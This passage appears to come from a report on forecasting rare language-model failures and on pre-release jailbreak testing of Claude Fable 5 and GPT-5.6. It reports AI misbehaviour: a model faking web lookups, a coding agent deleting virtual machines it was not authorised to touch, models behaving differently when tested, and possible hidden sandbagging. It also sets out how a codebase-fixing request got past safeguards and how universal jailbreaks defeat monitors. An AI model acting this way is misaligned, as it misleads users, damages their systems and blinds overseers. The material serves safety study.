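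Much of the later work tries to estimate small probabilities with less compute. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) names importance sampling as the usual alternative to extrapolation. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in a million attempts, and an altered copy gives the same reply 10% of the time. A tester samples 1,000 replies from the copy and gets about 100 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, because the copy is 100,000 times as likely to produce it. The total is 0.001 failures in 1,000 replies, or one in a million, which matches the original model's rate. With the original model, the tester would need a million samples to expect one failure.

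Rico Angell and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), used estimates for individual queries to forecast the risk from new ones. If a fraction *F* of the test queries have elicitation probabilities at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is

$$1-F^{\,n}$$

With *F* = 99.9% and 1,000 new queries, the forecast is 63%. If no test query exceeded the threshold, *F* is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries, so this simple version still needs an extrapolated tail for the most extreme cases.

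*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* fine-tunes a model so that a fixed forecasting method, based on extreme value theory, predicts the model's worst risk scores more accurately. A developer could then rely more on a forecast made before release, although a more predictable model may still fail often.

### Why repeated attempts succeed at a regular rate

An attacker can also retry a refused request many times with random changes, a method called best-of-N jailbreaking that Hughes and colleagues described in 2024. They found that success rose smoothly with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law. This is surprising at first, because if each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which shrinks exponentially.

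The smooth curve comes from averaging over requests of different difficulty. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on one request, 1% on a second, 0.1% on a third and 0.01% on a fourth. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

| Attempts | 10% request | 1% request | 0.1% request | 0.01% request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
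| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

For each request, the model goes from nearly safe to nearly certain to fail over a fairly narrow range of attempts. The average failure rate across requests rises steadily, by 23 to 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts after the first ten, because the model starts to fail on another request each time.

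Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, borrows a model from physics to explain how difficulty varies. A trap model describes a particle that jiggles at the bottom of a hollow and escapes only if a chance fluctuation carries it over the edge. Here the hollow corresponds to refusing, and each reply is one attempt to escape. The probability that an altered request succeeds is

$$p=e^{-\alpha-\eta/T}$$

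with a maximum of 1. The barrier α belongs to the request, η is an extra barrier that depends on the particular random change, and *T* is the sampling temperature. Across requests, α follows a bell curve. Five numbers describe a language model completely: the average and spread of α, the average and spread of a parameter that sets how large η tends to be, and the correlation between α and that parameter.

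The trap model predicts that success does not follow a fixed power law. If the share of requests that have failed on all *N* attempts shrinks as *N*<sup>−ν</sup>, then ten times as many attempts divide that share by 10<sup>ν</sup>. In Biroli's measurements, ν rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, so ten times as many attempts would divide the share by only 1.3 at first but by about 100 later. A forecast that kept the exponent from the first few attempts would greatly overestimate how many requests still fail after many attempts.

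Biroli fitted the five numbers using up to 100 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests, then predicted the share of requests the model would still resist after as many as 10,000 versions. For two Qwen models, the predictions beyond the fitted range were off by about 23% on average. An earlier formula, which assumes a power law, was off by a factor of 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other.

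Other researchers had reported that success speeds up at very large numbers of attempts. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. In the table above, only the 0.01% request still has a real chance of not having succeeded after 10,000 attempts, so from then on the average follows that request's exponential curve. With a larger and more varied set of requests, harder ones would remain and the steady rise would continue for longer.

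The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, one of them a base model. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens, which requires access to the weights, but a smaller experiment with altered text showed the same pattern. The grading was also poor. In a sample of replies from one model, people agreed with only 14% of the main automatic grader's harmful flags. When Biroli repeated the forecasts for the two Qwen models with stricter grading, the estimated barriers rose and the forecasts remained about as accurate, so the shape of the curve seems more trustworthy than the absolute failure rates.

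### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Jones and Biroli both needed test requests for harms that someone had already named. OpenAI uses a different method, called deployment simulation, that starts from ordinary conversations:

1. Sample conversations that users had with the previous model, and remove information that identifies them.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and delete what followed.
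3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search the replies for new kinds.
5. After release, apply the same labels to real conversations and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median error in the forecast rates of misbehaviour was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of some misbehaviour was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about ten times as big.

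*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which cover only disallowed content and use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in seven. The simulation's one error was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would become rarer but which became 1.7 times as common.

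The 12 out of 13 figure covers only large changes, and nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so it is less useful for making decisions than it looks. With small changes included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20 out of 27 changes, compared with 16 for the usual tests.

A still simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, which is close to chance, and its overall score was no better than the assumption's. But it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation is therefore most useful for detecting large changes, and adds little when successive models behave alike.

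OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded them before seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues add that they registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts in April, a day before they first looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods. Even with these revisions, the forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome, but some were made after the release.

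### A new misbehaviour, found in retrospect

The simulation can also reveal a failure that nobody has named yet. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had looked something up, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. When Williams and colleagues applied their automatic search to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found this behaviour. They know of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations during the period.

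The researchers ran this search after GPT-5.1's release, when they already knew what it should find. It is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and they call it only limited evidence of the method's sensitivity. Still, the search found the model misusing a browser as a calculator without anyone having written a test for that, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing one in advance.

The behaviour's rate was hard to predict even though the behaviour was already known. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11, so assuming no change would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of only 3.2.

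To find the cause of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again using conversations from its own release. Since the users' messages were now the right ones, any remaining error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can probably fix much of this mismatch, since part of it came from generating the simulated replies with different software from the real service's.

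Rare failures are harder to anticipate because a search can miss them. Williams and colleagues calculated the lowest rate at which their search of GPT-5.4's real conversations could be expected to find a new behaviour. They assumed that the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. This gave a rate of 2.9 in 100,000, at which a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search is more likely to miss behaviours rarer than this.

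OpenAI says the simulation can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. The company still relies on red-teaming and targeted tests for such failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty measuring rare failures, and adds that a failure's probability has no definite value until someone specifies how likely each possible input is.

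### Coding agents and later releases

Besides writing replies, a coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over the network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses.

They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each with simulated tools. To measure realism, they showed another model the real and simulated versions and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulation of the tools, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model simulating the tools the original record of the task, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.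 The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content about as often overall as GPT-5.5. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that harmful mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Up to one comparison in ten could by chance pass the threshold for reporting a change, and OpenAI did not correct for making many comparisons.

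The value of such forecasts depends on someone checking them later. In the same document, OpenAI says it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much for the figures to be comparable. It did check how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but not how well it predicts the behaviour of a model that nobody has used yet.

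OpenAI made a closer comparison with real use by monitoring how its own staff used GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent. The simulation had indicated that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and the monitoring showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them. The agreement is encouraging, but some of the simulated tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based purely on use of the old model.

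OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This forecast covers tasks like those of OpenAI's employees, and outside customers may use the model quite differently.

### Attackers, users and models that respond to the forecast

Extrapolation from test queries assumes that later queries come independently from the same source. An attacker who finds one query that sometimes works can break this assumption by sending it repeatedly. In the invented example, the worst of a million queries succeeds 1.7% of the time, so a user who sent it once would probably get a refusal. An attacker who sent it 100 times would have an 81% chance of at least one harmful reply. If the attacker then shared the query, it would no longer be rare. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers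 who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

Deployment simulation has a related gap. For ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and programs that connect to the model directly. Someone planning serious misuse has reason to refuse permission or use one of these other routes. The forecasts may therefore be less accurate for the attackers who could do the most damage than for ordinary users.

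Ordinary users change too. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions at the time. Using more recent conversations should help with gradual drift. But those conversations can't show what people will ask of an ability the old model lacked, and Wei and colleagues' theory of mismatched generalisation suggests that new abilities will also bring new jailbreaks. Developers can partly compensate by continuing to forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning of how close a model is to a serious failure.

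Outsiders can't normally replay a company's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons. Independent researchers can therefore make rough forecasts with chats that are two or three years old.

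A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Replaying real conversations reduces this risk considerably. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but it classified at least 98.9% of examples in every conventional test that way. In one group of conventional tests for misbehaviour, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use.

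These comparisons can detect only what appears in a model's output. The graders for misaligned behaviour rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to the news outlet Transformer, the company admitted that if the model secretly held back its abilities in a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Checking the forecast against real use might not expose such a problem, because OpenAI applies the same graders before and after release. If a model stopped writing down its intentions, the measured rate of deception could fall both in testing and in real use, and the forecast would appear accurate.

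## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: testing before release, and what testing missed

Developers can learn little about determined attackers from forecasts built on ordinary conversations, so they also have people attack a model before its release. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 this way at length before releasing it on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, which had learned of a way past the model's safeguards, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user, and the company withdrew the model from everyone. In July OpenAI made GPT-5.6 broadly available, although British government testers had broken its safeguards in every round of testing up to then.

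### What testers had tried by June 2026

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes this class of model as excellent at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to break into systems. In April 2026, it gave the first such model only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It added safeguard classifiers to Fable 5 that cover hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notifies the user. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

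Anthropic had for some time been training such classifiers from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. In early 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the company reported that 183 people had attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. With a more lenient version, automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without a classifier, and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then let the public attack a demonstration for about a week. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

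The tests of Fable 5 also concentrated on universal jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find, produced none in over 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming firms found none that worked on long hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief first session. Another tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about hacking, both plainly worded and rewritten with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. Anthropic puts the total testing time, including work by its own staff and the US government, at thousands of hours.

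A bound like the one for test queries applies to hours of searching. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at random, on average once every *m* hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

$$e^{-1000/m}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx 334$$

at the usual 95% bound. The result of the bounty is therefore compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 334 hours of effort. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, who could put in that many hours very quickly if even a few of them tried. The estimate also assumes that later attackers are no more skilled than the bounty hunters.

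Anthropic said in its launch announcement that preventing jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they used one widely. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days. Anthropic had thus publicly predicted that weaknesses would remain, but not what the first notable one would look like.

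### The Amazon report and the government's order

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

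The government's order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said that the government had cited national security, but that the letter gave no details of the concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one possible narrow jailbreak. Most public information about the government's reasoning therefore comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order.

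A case for acting quickly is easy to make. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and researchers had got past them in at least one respect by the third day after release. An official who read the Amazon report on 12 June could not have known whether the same method would work for more dangerous requests.

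Anthropic responded by testing other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had received the Amazon report from Anthropic, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents of the report. Anthropic also said that if governments routinely recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release anything new.

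The comparison with other models is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the method could have produced. A request to fix code reads the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only Fable 5 could find, so a classifier that allows the request in the first case may well allow it in the second. Anthropic says that the method exposed no hacking ability unique to this class of model, but it doesn't report trying the method on code with harder flaws.

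Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, makes the related point about the bypass that asking a model for defensive work gets it to do much of the work an attacker would want. Fixing a flaw requires recognising it, so a model that helps people write secure code will always have to find flaws, even if its developer trains it to refuse to write exploits.

### The return of Fable 5

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

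Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers one known technique, so it is little guide to how the classifier will handle the next one, just as a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early is little guide to how KataGo will handle other attacks. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the fix inconveniences ordinary programmers, although Anthropic considered the behaviour it targets low-risk.

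Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led it to act. The two judgements can be consistent, because safeguards may be stronger than any earlier ones and still too weak for this model.

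Other claims about Fable 5 remain unverified. A jailbreaker who posts as Pliny claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said Fable 5 had not written some of the published outputs and that others contained only general information available elsewhere. The system passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a user could mistake that model's answer for a successful jailbreak of Fable 5, though Anthropic did not say that this had happened here. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

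### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A classifier might score each request from 0 to 100 by how dangerous it looks. A request to fix a typo in code scores 5, one to look for flaws in the code scores 20, one to write an exploit scores 70, and one to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, scores 95. If the developer blocks everything above 60, a disguise that lowers every score by 15 points brings the exploit request down to 55, and it gets through. If the developer blocks everything above 10, the only additional request the disguise gets through is the search for flaws, because the exploit still scores 55 and the ransomware 80.

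With the lower threshold, a minor jailbreak lets through only requests from the margin, and Anthropic places all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June in this category. A more serious but still narrow jailbreak would unlock one particular harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak would bring all the scores below the threshold at once, however wide the margin.

The margin depends on dangerous requests looking dangerous. It offers little protection against a request for ransomware disguised as homework, or against requests like those in the Amazon method, which look routine because such requests usually are.

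Harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even a small error rate produces many false positives. Suppose that 100 of a million coding requests are malicious, and that a strict classifier catches 99 of them but also blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It will block about 20,000 harmless requests, which is roughly 99.5% of all the requests it blocks.

After the model's return, Anthropic published the boundaries it wants the classifiers to observe, in four categories:

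- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits or testing a company's defences by breaking in. Security professionals do this work legitimately, but the classifiers should block it until Anthropic can better identify who is asking.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers should allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction as part of the margin.
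- Benign uses, such as debugging and fixing simple flaws, which the classifiers should block only by mistake.

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained belongs in the third category. The exploit looks more like the second category, which Anthropic wants to block. Anthropic's defence of that case therefore depends on how easy the exploit was, but difficulty isn't part of the classifier's categories for exploits.

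Beneficial and harmful biology research can be hard to distinguish. For example, scientists made captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then consulted experts, added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the classifier's constitution, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it reported that these changes had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

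Anthropic also changed which hacking requests it blocks. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the safeguards on Fable 5's September successor produce 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction comes from a change of policy, since Anthropic now allows some requests that it used to block. Users may search for software flaws with Fable 5.1, though not write exploits for them. Within three months, Anthropic had permitted much of the behaviour for which the government had suspended Fable 5.

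### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria, which the table summarises.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences |
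| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, and the finder keeps it confidential | Already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a risk several times greater than the last. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness or if the model has revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

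Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero for capability gain, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain receives CJS-0 without further scoring. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the bypass would probably have received that rating. The draft thus turns the company's argument from June into a general rule, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in doing. The rule is still reasonable, because withdrawing one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from another.

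Stopping when capability gain scores zero can underrate a jailbreak, because the score reflects only what the jailbreak has produced so far, and the person who reported it may have tried it only on an easy task. A method that would work equally well on hard targets should score highly for breadth, but reviewers never score breadth if capability gain is zero. They would have to notice the problem and use their discretion to raise the level. It would be better to try every new jailbreak on harder tasks before scoring it, and that test would also have settled most of the argument about Fable 5.

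### The safeguards around GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. The US government also restricted access to it, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports, but the models were broadly available when OpenAI described their safeguards in July. The company uses defence in depth:

1. Alignment training teaches the models to refuse dangerous requests.
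2. In Sol and Terra, the middle model, classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it.
3. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or hacking and passes them to a "safety reasoner", a language model that judges whether the reply breaks OpenAI's rules.
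4. Other automated systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the account.

Vetted researchers and defenders can apply for less restrictive limits.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from safeguards outside the model. When OpenAI attacked Sol without those safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. In biology, the share of safe replies to the most severe requests fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%, while the share of harmless questions it answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. But OpenAI says the full safeguards for hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' safeguards did.

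OpenAI tested the monitoring system on examples of high-risk use. The system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the hacking examples. OpenAI chose difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic and cases that its investigators particularly wanted to catch, so these rates don't measure how often the system catches typical misuse. They also don't measure how well it withstands someone trying to deceive it.

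OpenAI argues that missing a single message matters less than it appears to, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps. If the monitor missed each step with a probability of 19.4%, independently of the others, an attacker would get five steps in a row past it only once in about 3,600 attempts:

$$0.194^5\approx 0.00027$$

A universal jailbreak removes this protection. An attacker can use the same disguise to get past the monitor at every step, so success at the first step makes success at the rest likely. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work for only one task.

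### Automated search and human experts

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of running one A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, for 80 years. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against this jailbreak, the figure dropped to zero.

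The zero result applies only to that jailbreak, and a changed defence has to be tested with new attacks, as the image defences of 2018 had shown. OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations test the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. Unlike outsiders, they could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

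The UK AI Security Institute had similar access, and also knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing. Some worked on long tasks in which the model found flaws and developed exploits on its own. The Institute often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but the Institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

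The Institute had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 earlier in the year. The Decoder reports that the Institute's researchers developed it in six hours and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it also worked in long tasks with many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the Institute had a configuration problem, so the Institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked.

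The two results are hard to compare precisely, because "within hours" is only a rough figure and the testers' access may have changed between models. Still, nothing in them suggests that the new layers slowed these experts dramatically. The cycle of repairs and new jailbreaks also resembles the history of KataGo.

The experts also did better than the automated search, whose best jailbreak worked on only a tenth of the tasks before any repairs. This comparison is also rough, because the Institute may have tested its jailbreaks on different tasks and against a different version of the safeguards. But a developer that relied on the automated search alone would have launched the model with a measured success rate of zero for jailbreaks, unaware that people could still bypass the safeguards.

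### What a jailbreak costs

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an announcement that compares four leading models under identical conditions. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. The estimates for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were both jailbroken, were about $58 and $278 respectively.

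The researchers collected published jailbreak techniques, added a few of their own and combined them into about 1,500 attacks. They chose some combinations at random and let an expert favour promising techniques in others. They deliberately did not run the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave. They left out adaptive attacks that learn from each refusal.

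An attacker can expect to spend about $58 on a working universal jailbreak for Grok, but nobody knows what one for Fable 5 would cost, because the search ended without finding any. The $14,000 is a lower limit only for this way of searching, and a more skilled attacker might spend less.

The table sets FAR.AI's results beside those for OpenAI's models.

| Test | How the attackers worked | Result |
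|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 | Experts, for six hours | A universal jailbreak for hacking |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 | Experts over several rounds, with inside information about the safeguards | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round |
| OpenAI's automated search, GPT-5.6 Sol | More than 700,000 GPU hours | Best jailbreak solved 10% of tasks, then none after repairs |
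| FAR.AI, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | About 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques | No universal jailbreak |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same combinations | Hundreds of universal jailbreaks on each |

GPT-5.6 failed every round of the Institute's test and passed FAR.AI's completely, and both results can be correct because the tests measured different things. FAR.AI measured average-case vulnerability by sampling from a fixed collection of attacks built from known tricks. If all 1,500 failed, the usual 95% bound implies that fewer than about 0.2% of similar combinations would work. The Institute searched for the worst case, and its experts could build on what they learned from each attempt.

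The testers' inside information probably helped a lot. They could see from classifier labels and the monitor's written reasoning which change brought an attack closer to success, just as the refusals revealed the 20-digit number one digit at a time. Ordinary attackers get some feedback too, but much less. Fable 5, for instance, notifies users whenever a classifier sends their request to another model, so they know which attempts failed. They may also lose their accounts after repeated failures.

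The tests also differed in timing. OpenAI had worked to block the Institute's known jailbreaks by launch, and FAR.AI announced its results almost three weeks after the system card. The later test therefore doesn't show whether the Institute could have broken the same version with another few hours. OpenAI kept the same safeguards for its August update of GPT-5.6.

There is less evidence that experts can break Fable 5's safeguards than GPT-5.6's. By launch, the Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak but had not found one, in a session that Anthropic describes as brief. Fable 5 may be harder to break, or the testers may only have had less time or different access.

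FAR.AI's test is most useful as a minimum standard. Any developer can run published techniques against its own model before release, and if hundreds of combinations of them work, people with little skill and a few hundred dollars can jailbreak the model. Passing shows that an attacker will need something better than published techniques, which helps because most would-be attackers are not experts with inside information.

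Safeguards on one model protect the public less than they protect that model, because an attacker can choose which model to attack. If Grok can already help with a task, a criminal has no reason to spend $14,000 on Fable 5. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 therefore prevent only harm that requires abilities the weakly protected models lack. As those models improve, strong safeguards on other models will prevent less and less harm, unless the developers of the weakly protected models raise their standards too.

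## Engineering for behaviour that cannot be fully described

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that the UK AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had already found. A developer in that position has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and justify the decision to other people, even though neither it nor they can check every input. The most developed proposal for justifying such a decision is the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

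### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, companies in energy and transport had mostly shown that their designs were safe by following detailed rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because it gave companies little reason to examine how their systems might fail. With a safety case, reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the company convinces them otherwise. The method later spread to aviation, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in the same diagram notation.

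In the scheme that Buhl and colleagues describe, a safety case has four parts:

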